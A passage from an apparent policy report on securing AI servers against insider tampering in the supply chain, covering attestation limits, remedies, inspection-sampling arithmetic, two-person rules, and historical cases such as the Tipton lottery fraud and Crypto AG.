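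According to the NSA, the firmware check works similarly, using a reference manifest that the manufacturer creates during production. The NSA's free software for both checks, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, is a prototype that its developers do not intend for production use. However, NIST has demonstrated checks of this kind on delivered computers.

### Five insiders against the checks

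A warehouse worker has access to the equipment but not the keys, so a counterfeit GPU would fail attestation because it has no identity key with an NVIDIA certificate, and altered firmware should fail secure boot. But a used GPU of the same model would pass both checks, and the buyer would notice the swap only by comparing the GPU's identity with the platform certificate or the factory's serial-number list. Attestation doesn't detect diversion either, since a genuine GPU produces a valid report for any owner. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and GPU identities through the service, which might help locate a diverted unit if its new owner uses the service openly.

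An assembly technician can open the machine and swap a part. If the swap happens after the factory issues the platform certificate, the certificate should expose it. If the swap happens before, the certificate will list the wrong part and still have a valid signature. The technician could also rewire the board or add a listening device, and attestation measures neither. In confidential computing mode, encryption protects most of the data passing between the main processor and the GPU. However, researchers have used physical attacks to defeat attestation on shipped machines.

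A firmware engineer can alter the source code before the vendor signs it. Every later check then passes, because the altered release is signed as the official one. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data centre designs and standards, lists this as a threat.

Someone with access to the firmware-signing key can get any code past secure boot. Attestation can still catch that code, because its measurement will not match any published reference value. This check fails if the same person can also publish reference values, so a vendor should assign signing and publishing to different people with separate keys.

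The person who provisions device identities can do the most damage to attestation. With a copy of a device's secret, an attacker could imitate that device in software and sign a report containing any measurements the reference file allows. CHIPS Alliance warns vendors about equipment that loads the same secret into several devices, and about systems that replace a certificate request with a false one before it reaches the signing authority. Newer versions of Caliptra protect the integrity of those requests and can generate the secret inside the chip, so the factory equipment never has to supply it.

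The owner-period identity helps against a secret stolen before delivery, but only if the first registration is secure. During registration, the only cryptographic evidence for the new identity is the factory identity, which the thief can imitate. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone and to protect registration from remote interference. An owner might register each chip over a direct connection in a locked room, but this would be slow for thousands of chips.

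### Why a match cannot reveal an earlier change

Suppose a vendor means to release firmware f, but an insider changes it to g before the build. The vendor then builds and signs g and publishes its hash, R = H(g), as the reference value. The customer's GPU loads g and reports m = H(g). The verifier finds that m = R and accepts. It has no H(f) to compare with m, because the vendor never built f.

If the insider makes the same change after publication, the verifier rejects it because the GPU reports H(g) and the reference is H(f). Whether the verifier rejects the change therefore depends on when it was made, not on how harmful it is.

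According to NVIDIA's introduction to its reference service, the company generates reference values during the driver and firmware builds. This avoids copying errors, but a change made before the build will appear in both the firmware and its reference values, so the two will still match. NVIDIA says attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but a match supports "unmodified" only from the build onwards and is not evidence about anyone's intentions.

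The comparison does not cover changes to the circuits. NVIDIA measures hardware settings and start-up states as well as firmware, but a hardware Trojan that does not change these values would not affect the result. Finding it would require examining the chip and checking it against the approved design. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list that check as an open research problem. They also name untrusted suppliers as a severe difficulty for any scheme that relies on security features built into AI chips.

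Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made a broader argument about trust in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers turn human-readable source code into code a machine can run. Thompson described one that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. A reviewer could find this trick in the compiler's source code, so he added a second trick that inserts both whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source. Every later compiler built from the clean source would still contain them, because the compiler that builds it puts them back.

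Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create, especially code from "companies that employ people like me". He added that such tricks are harder to detect at lower levels of a system, where firmware runs. An insider at an AI hardware vendor can tamper with firmware by altering the build tools and leaving the source code untouched, so even a line-by-line review of the source would not reveal the change.

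Attestation is still worth having because warehouse workers, carriers and most assembly staff cannot alter firmware unnoticed if the buyer checks it properly. That leaves the vendor with a much smaller group to supervise, mainly people with access to source code, build systems, signing keys and device secrets.

### Partial remedies and what they cost

A vendor can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. An insider then cannot copy the key but could still use the module to sign a malicious file, so the vendor can also require several people to approve each signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends this combination to protect a different kind of key, one that would license AI chips to run, and suggests that the approvers be independent parties. It also proposes a different key for each batch of chips, so that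 one stolen key affects fewer chips.

Requiring several people to approve each firmware signature delays releases somewhat, including urgent security fixes. It also makes careful key backups necessary, since a vendor that loses the key may be unable to update machines already in use. Several approvers make it much harder for a rogue key-holder to misuse the key, but they do little to stop a rogue engineer if they see only a version number and a hash. Caliptra's owner signature adds an approver who works for the buyer, but the buyer then has to sign every update and needs some basis for deciding whether to sign.

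Reproducible builds would give approvers a way to check firmware for tampering. The vendor sets up its build process so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. A second team then builds the firmware on separate machines, and the hashes of the two builds should match. If an insider tampered with one build server, the hashes will differ. Engineers first have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and file order, and keep old versions of the tools.

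Outsiders can repeat the build only if they have the source, which is public for Caliptra's firmware but mostly closed for the H100's. For the H100, NVIDIA would have to use a separate internal team or give an outside reviewer access. A reproducible build also does not reveal a malicious change in the source code, or Thompson's trick if both teams use the same infected compiler. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a way to detect an infected compiler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect compiler. This works unless both compilers contain the same trick, but it requires a second compiler that can handle the code.

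A firmware transparency log is a public list of every release that the vendor has signed. Each new entry changes a running hash of the whole list, so anyone who saved an earlier hash can tell if the operator later deletes or edits an entry. Web browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates. If the buyer's verifier rejects firmware that is missing from the log, an insider who signs a special build for one AI developer would have to publish its hash there, where the vendor's staff could notice a release that nobody authorised.

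The log does not show whether a release is safe, and it helps only if somebody watches it. The vendor also has to reveal how many versions exist and when it signed them. Independent parties need to save and compare the running hashes, since a dishonest operator could otherwise show different lists to different customers. NVIDIA's reference service lets anyone request a list of the available reference files, but NVIDIA controls that list and could quietly edit it, so it does not offer the same protection as the log.

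#### Outside review of firmware source

Independent reviewers can check firmware source code for changes made by a rogue engineer. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project on a shared review programme, partly because each cloud company had been commissioning reviews for its own use only. Under the project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), known as S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses an approved reviewer and gives it the source code. The first scope of review covers vulnerabilities, hard-coded passwords, leftover debugging functions and ways around secure boot. The second adds the boundaries between components, and the third adds resistance to physical attack. The vendor fixes the problems, the reviewer checks the fixes, and a signed public report lists the hash of the reviewed firmware.

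A buyer can compare that hash with the firmware it receives. But if the reviewer takes the hash from the vendor and doesn't build the firmware from the source code it read, an insider could supply clean source code and ship different firmware. Reproducible builds would let the reviewer detect the mismatch. A skilled engineer could also disguise a back door as a programming mistake, which a reviewer might miss or report without suspecting sabotage.

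The framework bars a reviewer from being under the control of a company it audits, and the Project can suspend or revoke a reviewer's approval. The vendor still has a good deal of influence. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), written for the approved reviewer NCC Group, explains that reviews have no pass or fail result and that nothing becomes public unless the vendor asks. A reviewer can refuse to issue the report if the vendor withholds too much information. Each new firmware release needs a follow-up review of the changes to keep its endorsement, so the expense continues as long as the vendor issues updates.

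NCC Group reviewed an early version of Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023 (*Public Report*, 2023). The firmware company AMI reports that community editions of its boot and BMC firmware went through S.A.F.E. reviews in 2024. If a server maker customises that code, the firmware it ships has a different hash, and the published report doesn't cover it.

The Open Compute Project added specific security requirements, called S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one company's review service, they include protection against returning to old firmware versions and measurement of firmware by a root of trust, preferably Caliptra. A device that misses a requirement does not automatically fail, because the reviewer can explain why it is still secure. The buyer has to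 read that explanation and decide whether to accept it.

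## What calculation says about spot checks and two-person rules

Attestation misses some changes, so somebody has to inspect the equipment for them, but no buyer can take apart every server in a large delivery. Simple probability gives the highest chance that a sample of a given size will catch such changes, which helps with a choice that Thiergart and colleagues leave to the buyer. The same arithmetic applies to two-person rules at the vendor. Several of the inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured them.

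### The chance of catching an altered server

Suppose an insider has altered k of the servers in a delivery. The buyer tests a randomly chosen fraction f of the delivery, and the test detects an altered server with probability s.

```
Inspectors catch one particular altered server:   f × s
They miss it:                                     1 − fs
They miss all k:                                  (1 − fs)^k
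They catch at least one:                          1 − (1 − fs)^k
```

If a buyer inspects 300 servers from a shipment of 10,000, the fraction inspected is f = 0.03. If 10 servers in the shipment have been altered, the chance of catching at least one with a perfect test is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. With a test that misses half of the altered servers inspected, the chance is 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%.

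The formula treats each server's selection as independent, which is slightly wrong for a sample of fixed size. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the exact formula for a perfect test, which also comes to 26% here. The two results differ noticeably only when the altered units are a large share of the batch.

Border inspectors face the same problem when they look for pests in plant shipments. For a lot of 10,000 units with 0.1% affected, the tables in the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) give a sample size of 2,588 units for a 95% chance of detection and 3,689 for 99%.

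| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections catch one: perfect test | Same, if the test misses half | Inspections needed for 95%: perfect test | Same, if the test misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 9,500 | Impossible |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | About 300 | About 600 |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About 60 | About 120 |

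Sampling works well when an insider alters a sizeable share of a delivery, but badly when the insider alters only a few chosen machines. If 300 inspections find nothing, the buyer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the servers have a change the test would detect, but in a large delivery that could still be dozens of servers.

### How many altered servers would matter

The insider chooses k, the number of tampered units, and someone who understands the formula will keep it small. The buyer should therefore base the sample size on the smallest number of tampered units that could do serious harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, its detection probability is the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear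 material.

For model theft, the significant quantity might be a single server, if it holds the whole model. Other violations need far more equipment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden training run. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that needs some 4,000 chips for a year. Catching a run that needs only ten chips with the same probability would take about 24,300 inspections.

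A foundry insider who alters the layout puts the Trojan in every chip made from it. A laboratory could therefore cut up just one or two chips, and whether it finds the Trojan depends entirely on s, the chance that the examination detects it. Later experiments measured how often such examinations succeed.

Diversion is easier to detect than tampering because a missing server changes the count. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That is 420 inspections in total, each a site visit at which the auditor compares the number of servers with the records. An altered server would still be in its rack, so the count would not reveal the tampering.

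### What a test that misses half can mean

If a tired inspector overlooks half of the altered servers at random, inspecting all 10,000 servers would still catch at least one of the ten altered ones 99.9% of the time. But the test might instead detect one kind of change and miss another, with an even chance that the insider used the kind it detects. One insider probably alters all ten servers in the same way, so the test would detect either all of them or none. Inspecting 300 servers then succeeds about 13% of the time, almost the same as with random misses, but inspecting all 10,000 succeeds only 50% of the time. A buyer who suspects this problem should add a different kind of test instead of enlarging the sample.

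The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine servers. Inspecting 300 servers would produce about three false alarms, while the sample would contain only 0.3 altered servers on average. Staff who have investigated twenty harmless anomalies in a row may stop looking closely at the next one.

### When the insider knows the sample

All of these figures hold only if the insider cannot find out which servers the buyer will inspect. An insider who sees the list in time can avoid altering any server on it, and the chance of detection falls to zero whatever the sample size. If there is a 50% chance that the list leaks, the 26% in the example falls to 13%.

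The insider may not need the list if the choice is predictable. Inspectors who open whichever pallets are nearest the door are not sampling at random, and the International Plant Protection Convention warns that such methods support no statistical conclusion. Checking whole racks can also make detection less likely. If the buyer inspects 300 servers by checking 30 complete racks of ten, and the insider has put all ten altered servers in one rack, the chance of finding any of them is 3%, compared with 26% if the 300 servers were picked individually at random.

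Someone who runs the draw can also repeat it in secret until the sample contains no altered unit. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that with ten bad items in 1,000 and a 10% sample, five hidden attempts raise the chance of missing all ten from 35% to 88%. Even with the 2,600-server sample in the earlier example, five attempts would raise the chance of missing the tampering from 5% to about 23%.

The remedy was designed for private datasets. The data holder first commits to a list of all the items by registering a coded version with several independent servers. A public source that issues a new random value every three seconds then determines which items are sampled, so nobody can know the selection beforehand and anyone can check it afterwards. If the holder cannot produce a selected item, that counts as a failure.

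A vendor and buyer could do the same with serial numbers. The protection would be weaker, because an insider can move a serial label to another server after the draw but cannot change a file without breaking the match with its code. The list must also include every server, and the protocol cannot check that it does.

An insider may stage an inspection, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A buyer worried about tampering could similarly send a random sample of servers to a laboratory that the vendor did not choose.

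### Choosing where to look

Buyers can improve the odds by inspecting the most sensitive machines more often. If 1,000 of the 10,000 servers will hold model weights, concentrating all 300 inspections on them raises the chance of catching a single altered server in that group from 3% to 30%. But an insider who learns of this policy can tamper with one of the other 9,000 instead, so *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), a paper on security screening, advises against excluding any item that could be the bad one.

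The buyer could also wait until after delivery and pick the 1,000 sensitive servers at random. A single altered server would then have a 10% chance of being picked and, if picked, a 70% chance of escaping inspection, so the insider would succeed 7% of the time. With ten altered servers, the chance that at least one is picked and escapes inspection rises to about 52%.

A low chance of detection may still deter an insider who has a lot to lose. Karamuk and colleagues show that a risk-neutral person gains nothing on average from cheating if the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R), where G is the gain from escaping and R the loss from being caught. If that chance is 3%, the loss has to be at least 32 times the gain. But finding an altered server does not identify who altered it, and if investigators trace the culprit only half the time, the loss has to be about 66 times the gain. The loss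 might be that large for a factory worker who is offered a modest bribe and risks a long prison sentence, but probably not for an agent whose government promises protection.

### Two people instead of one

Suppose a technician and a witness handle each server together, and each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

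But the technician may recruit the witness. If a corrupt technician succeeds in doing so one time in ten, the probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times higher. If honest witnesses also overlook half of all swaps, it rises to 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.0055, just over half the probability with no witness. The last column of the table applies each figure to a supply chain with 200 such pairs, assuming the pairs are independent.

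| Assumption about the witness | Chance that a given pair lets tampering through | Chance that at least one of 200 pairs does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and always attentive | 0.0001 | 2% |
| Recruited one time in ten, otherwise attentive | 0.001 | 18% |
| Recruited one time in ten, otherwise overlooks half | 0.0055 | 67% |
| Absent when the technician acts | 0.01 | 87% |

These figures assume that only the technician starts the scheme. If the witness could start it too, all but the first would roughly double.

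The last row matters because the technician can choose when to tamper. If a factory waives the rule on one night shift in twenty, an insider can wait for that shift, so the factory cannot count on 95% of the protection. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a review of mistakes in nuclear and other security, lists inappropriate waiving of rules and exaggerated faith in group loyalty among common organisational practices.

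Robbers have also defeated two-person control by force. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, according to Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), an employee told robbers which two guards held the keys and parts of the vault combination, and the robbers threatened those guards until they opened the vault. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank by threatening the families of two officials who had vault keys. Neither robbery required corrupting the second person, so a calculation based only on willing accomplices understates the risk.

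### Do people in pairs behave independently?

Experiments with small sums of money suggest that two people who decide together do not act independently. In Schikora (2011), *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, participants played a bribery game in which an official could accept money and return a favour that harmed the public. In some versions, two officials decided together, and either could block the deal. If they had acted independently, the second official could only have reduced corruption, but corrupt deals became more frequent. In the officials' messages to each other, arguments about profit crowded out concern for others.

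The officials in the experiment risked no punishment, and the bribe they discussed was already on offer. A factory technician has to raise the subject first and may lose a job or go to prison if the witness reports it. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the assumption of independence but can't be used to estimate a recruitment rate for factories. Results also vary with the design. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side and found no effect in a single round but fewer bribes when the game was repeated.

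Familiarity seems to make collusion easier, which supports rotating the pairs. In the face-to-face experiment reported in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, more participants lied the longer they worked with the same partner. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* describes an earlier bribery game by Abbink in which participants who changed partners each round bribed less than those who kept the same partner.

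Rotation also gives a corrupt technician more people to approach. If each has a one in ten chance of agreeing and nobody ever reports the request, the technician will eventually find an accomplice. If half of those who refuse report it, the chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports the request falls to about 18%. Rotation therefore works best where staff can easily report an approach and expect managers to act on it.

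### Inputs nobody has measured

The 1% corruption rate is invented, and no published figure can replace it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 workplace frauds reported by the association's members. Some had three or more culprits, so collusion clearly happens, and the median loss in those cases was $324,000, against $55,000 for a single culprit. But the data include only discovered frauds and do not count honest employees, so they can't be used to calculate a corruption rate. According to ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026), 88% of the culprits had passed pre-employment checks without red flags. That does not show the checks were useless, because anyone they kept out is missing from the data.

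Some conclusions hold even though nobody knows how many servers a vendor insider would alter, how often inspection lists leak or how often factory staff agree to collude. If one server in 10,000 is altered, a random sample of 300 has at most a 3% chance of catching it, however good the test is. The proportion by which a witness reduces the risk depends on how often the witness colludes or fails to notice a swap, and not on the 1% rate, which cancels out. A vendor can measure how often witnesses fail to notice by having a trusted technician make harmless swaps and counting how many the witnesses report.

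## Confirmed cases of devices altered before delivery

Nobody has measured how often insiders alter equipment, but courts, official documents and manufacturers' admissions establish what some insiders changed and how the changes were discovered. The equipment ranges from slot machines to pagers. Several buyers relied on the kinds of checks an AI developer would use, including code reviews, witnessed builds and acceptance tests.

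### Two insiders who worked for themselves

Ronald Harris was a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state agency that regulates casinos. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*, he was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games for the board, which held source code that even the casinos could not see. The board's field agents checked slot machines by connecting a laptop to them. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. During inspections that should have caught such tampering, the program altered each machine an agent connected to, so that a certain sequence of coins would produce a jackpot.

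Harris and an accomplice stole from Nevada casinos between 1993 and 1995. Prosecutors could document only $42,000 in illegal jackpots from tax forms and said nobody knew the real total. Harris was caught through a different scheme, in which he used the source code of keno, a game similar to a lottery, to predict the numbers without touching the machine. In January 1995 Reid McNeal won $100,000 with those numbers at an Atlantic City casino. Staff became suspicious because McNeal wanted cash and had no identification. State troopers went with him to his hotel room to fetch identification and found Harris there with a portable computer and literature about keno.

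The board fired Harris within days, and in October 1995 it sent prosecutors a detailed explanation of the slot machine scheme. The Las Vegas Sun credits Rex Carlson, who managed the board's games laboratory, with uncovering it. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts in August 1996, and a Reno judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. Skilled staff could evidently find the change, but the board's routine checks do not seem to have prompted them to look for it.

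Eddie Tipton's position was closer to a vendor firmware engineer's. From 2003 to 2015 he worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several US states with the computers that draw winning numbers. Wisconsin received three in 2004. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), Tipton wrote their software, helped deliver them, sometimes had remote access for maintenance and took part in a software update in late 2007.

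The association normally sent its code to outside reviewers before a lottery used a new machine. Consultants who later examined the Wisconsin machines found that one file differed from the version intended for review. The altered file produced numbers that Tipton could predict, but only if the draw fell on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, on a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find this. Those three dates fall on a Wednesday or Saturday two times in seven, so an auditor who ran the machine on a randomly chosen evening would have had about a 1 in 430 chance (3/365 × 2/7) of meeting the conditions. Even then, the six numbers would have looked ordinary.

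Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who claimed a $2 million Wisconsin jackpot, told investigators how Tipton said he had got past the reviewers. In this second-hand account, Tipton compiled the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and inserted his own file without the auditor noticing. The file had the same size and checksum as the approved one. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and the simpler kinds can detect accidental errors but not a deliberate substitution. A cryptographic hash, which attestation uses, would be far harder to match.

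Tipton admitted in court that he had supplied winning numbers for jackpots in Colorado in 2005, Wisconsin in 2007, Kansas in 2010 and Oklahoma in 2011, according to CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*. All four states paid the jackpots. In 2006 a tipster told the authorities that Tipton's brother Tommy had $500,000 in consecutively numbered bills. But investigators did not know that Tommy's brother had built Colorado's machine, according to the ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge*.

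The scheme failed in Iowa, where Tipton himself bought a ticket worth $16.5 million in December 2010. His associates tried to collect the prize anonymously, but Iowa requires lottery winners to be publicly identified, so officials refused to pay and began an investigation. One caller knew the ticket's serial number, but his description of the buyer did not match the man in the shop's video. The authorities released that video in 2014, and Tipton's colleagues recognised him despite his disguise, according to The Gazette's *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (2017).

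A jury convicted Tipton in 2015 on circumstantial evidence, and his lawyer could still argue that nobody had shown any change to the computers. Tipton had been wiping machines as investigators closed in, but Wisconsin had retired its three machines in 2013 and locked them in storage. In January 2016, eight years after the first Wisconsin jackpot, the consultants reran the four suspicious draws on those machines and got exactly the numbers that had won. Secure storage had not exposed the tampering, but it preserved the machines that later proved it, which is a good reason for an AI developer to keep some retired servers locked away.

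The Iowa Supreme Court overturned Tipton's 2015 conviction because of unjustified delays in the investigation, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. By then he had agreed to plead guilty to a charge covering the whole scheme, and he began a sentence of up to 25 years in August 2017.

Iowa's lottery chief said that lotteries had since tightened the separation of duties. Colorado now uses machines from an independent vendor, and two testing laboratories certify them, according to Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*. Certification alone would not have stopped Tipton, whose code had already been through an outside review. Someone also has to check repeatedly that the file on the machine is still the certified one.

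### Card readers with an extra part inside

In 2008 investigators found payment terminals in European shops that copied customers' card numbers and PINs. A Wall Street Journal report in ePayment News' *More on Doctored POS Machines Made in China* (2008) describes a small wireless card hidden behind the terminal's motherboard. About once a day it called a number in Lahore, Pakistan, to upload data and receive instructions. It could limit its copying to certain types of card or go dormant, and it sent an average of five to ten card numbers. Early estimates put the losses at $50 million to $100 million.

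MasterCard saw a pattern of possible fraud in northern England, and a security guard at a British grocery shop separately noticed static on his mobile phone. Scotland Yard eventually connected the two and opened the shop's terminals. They looked normal from the outside but weighed about four ounces (110 grams) more than genuine ones. Teams then weighed thousands of terminals with precision scales and found hundreds of altered ones in five countries.

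Weighing was a cheap and effective test once investigators knew what to look for, but it would have been much less useful in a routine delivery check. On the 561 kg pallet in the earlier custody example, an extra 110 grams in each of the four servers would add 440 grams, which a scale that rounds to whole kilograms could easily miss.

It is less certain that insiders made the change. Joel Brenner, then the top US counterintelligence official, told the Daily Telegraph that a gang was suspected of altering the terminals during manufacture in China, according to Finextra's *Fraudsters rigging Chip and PIN terminals to steal data*. American Banker's *Chip and PIN fraudsters target our supermarkets* describes gangs that had supposedly infiltrated the factories and resealed the terminals as they came off the line. Consult Hyperion (2008), a payments consultancy, was openly sceptical of the factory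 story. Investigators had not identified the culprits when the story broke, so they could not rule out someone at a warehouse or freight company.

### Phones and TV boxes sold with malware

Changing the software on a consumer device before sale requires no extra parts, and one change can reach every unit of a model. In 2017 researchers at Dr.Web, a Russian antivirus company, found malware called Triada in the system software of several cheap Android phones. Google confirmed in 2019 that the infection had happened during production. To add features such as face unlock, the phone makers had sent their entire system software to an outside contractor, who returned it with Triada inside. The makers then installed the infected version on their phones. A server maker that hires a firm to customise its BMC firmware takes a similar risk, and attestation would not detect the tampering if the maker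 took its reference values from the contractor's version.

BADBOX 2.0 was much larger. This botnet, a network of infected devices under one group's remote control, consisted mostly of cheap TV boxes, tablets and projectors. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts it at more than 10 million devices, all running an open-source version of Android without Google's security protections. Google uncovered it with the security companies HUMAN Security and Trend Micro. The criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and other crimes.

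The FBI believes that criminals infected some of the 10 million devices before sale and others soon after set-up (Android Authority, 2025). No one has publicly shown which employees or companies installed the malware. Google's July 2025 lawsuit targeted 25 unidentified people or entities in China (The Hacker News, 2025), and in January 2026 the FBI and Google were still looking for the operators (Krebs on Security, 2026).

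Google named a company when it shut down the XCPE botnet in autumn 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concludes with high confidence that Videostrong Technology, a manufacturer of TV boxes, deliberately built a backdoor into its products and sold access to criminals. The botnet included more than 1.3 million devices. The researchers found the malware in many models and brands over several years, and concluded that it was not the work of "an isolated rogue insider". This is Google's assessment, not a court's finding, though Google took legal action against the servers behind the botnet.

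Unlike the BADBOX 2.0 devices, Videostrong's certified boxes had to pass Google's compatibility and security tests. The tests missed the malware because Videostrong disguised its code and loaded the malicious part only after the device's first start-up. Google has since changed its review process and banned Videostrong from making certified devices. Owners cannot easily remove the malware because its main component reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage after a restart, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026).

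A buyer can sometimes find such malware with modest equipment. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a hobbyist who bought a TV box for about $30 and, without letting it connect to the internet, copied its entire storage through a connection on the circuit board. The malware was on the system partition and was signed as a system application, so a check for a valid signature alone would probably have accepted it. The hobbyist had chosen a model named in official warnings, and so already had a strong suspicion that a buyer of new AI servers would not usually have.

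### States and whole companies

In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published internal documents of the US National Security Agency leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. They describe how agency staff, who had no connection to the manufacturer, redirected shipments of network equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would report back, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that the supply chain threat "is not theoretical".

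This was interdiction, so the manufacturers' background checks and two-person rules could not have prevented it. A good custody record might have shown an unexplained delay or a new seal, if the carrier had recorded both honestly.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, citing internal histories from the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, reported that the two agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had it sell machines whose encryption they could break. Later in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign ownership since 1993.

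Customers had been suspicious long before. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. The Post also reported that the company fired an engineer who had repaired Syria's machines without permission in the 1970s. Under a strict definition of tampering, the engineer's repair counts but the weak encryption does not, because the owners had authorised it.

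On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, had distributed them to its members. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, acknowledged in November 2024 that he had approved the operation.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm had made them under licence. Reuters reported that the explosive was hidden in the battery pack and that Hezbollah's acceptance inspection, which used airport security scanners, raised no alarm. Vetting a supplier's employees works only if the supplier is genuine, and here the sellers were apparently part of the operation.

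### What exposed the tampering

| Case | Who had access | What they changed, and when | Time unnoticed | First exposed by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Regulator's programmer | Inspection laptops, which then altered slot machines in casinos | Up to about 2 years | Suspicious keno claim | Guilty plea |
| Tipton | Developer's programmer | Lottery draw software, after outside review | About 10 years | Attempt to claim a prize anonymously | Guilty plea |
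| Payment terminals | Unknown; factory insiders suspected | Extra circuit card, at or soon after manufacture | About 9 months | Fraud pattern and phone static | Officials' statements |
| Triada | Software contractor | Phone system software, before sale | Not established | Outside researchers | Google's confirmation |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Unknown | Device software, before sale or soon after set-up | Not established | Google and security companies | Google's lawsuit, FBI's assessment |
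| XCPE | Manufacturer | TV box software, during production | Years | Google and security companies | Google's assessment |
| US interception | Government staff | Implants in network equipment, in transit | Not established | Leak | The agency's documents |
| Crypto AG | Secret owners | Encryption, at the design stage | Decades | Leak, after long suspicion | Agency histories, Swiss inquiry |
| Pagers | Israeli intelligence, apparently through suppliers | Explosive in batteries, before delivery | Months | The attack itself | Israel's acknowledgement |

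Of these nine cases, three first came to light through an anomaly, three through security researchers, two through leaks and one through the attack itself. None first came to light through a custody record or routine delivery check. A tip also identified Tipton, but only after the lottery had refused to pay.

Custody checks may still work, even though they did not make the first discovery in any of these nine cases. A receiving clerk who finds a swapped part normally returns the server, and the incident doesn't make the news. The nine cases are also well known, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, zero out of nine would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with custody checks accounting for as much as about 28% of first discoveries.

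The checks that did take place failed in ways that buyers of AI servers can learn from. Nevada's agents used a tool that the insider had altered, Wisconsin relied on a review of code that Tipton later replaced, and Google's tests missed software that loaded after the first start-up. A buyer can respond by obtaining its verifier software independently of the person running the inspection, comparing installed firmware with the approved version after every service visit, and repeating some acceptance tests weeks after installation.

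Harris and Tipton were each caught because an accomplice had to come forward to collect money, and the terminal gang's thefts appeared on customers' accounts. A buyer of AI hardware would be less likely to get clues like these, because someone who copied a model's weights would not have to present anything to the victim.

### How many cases stay hidden

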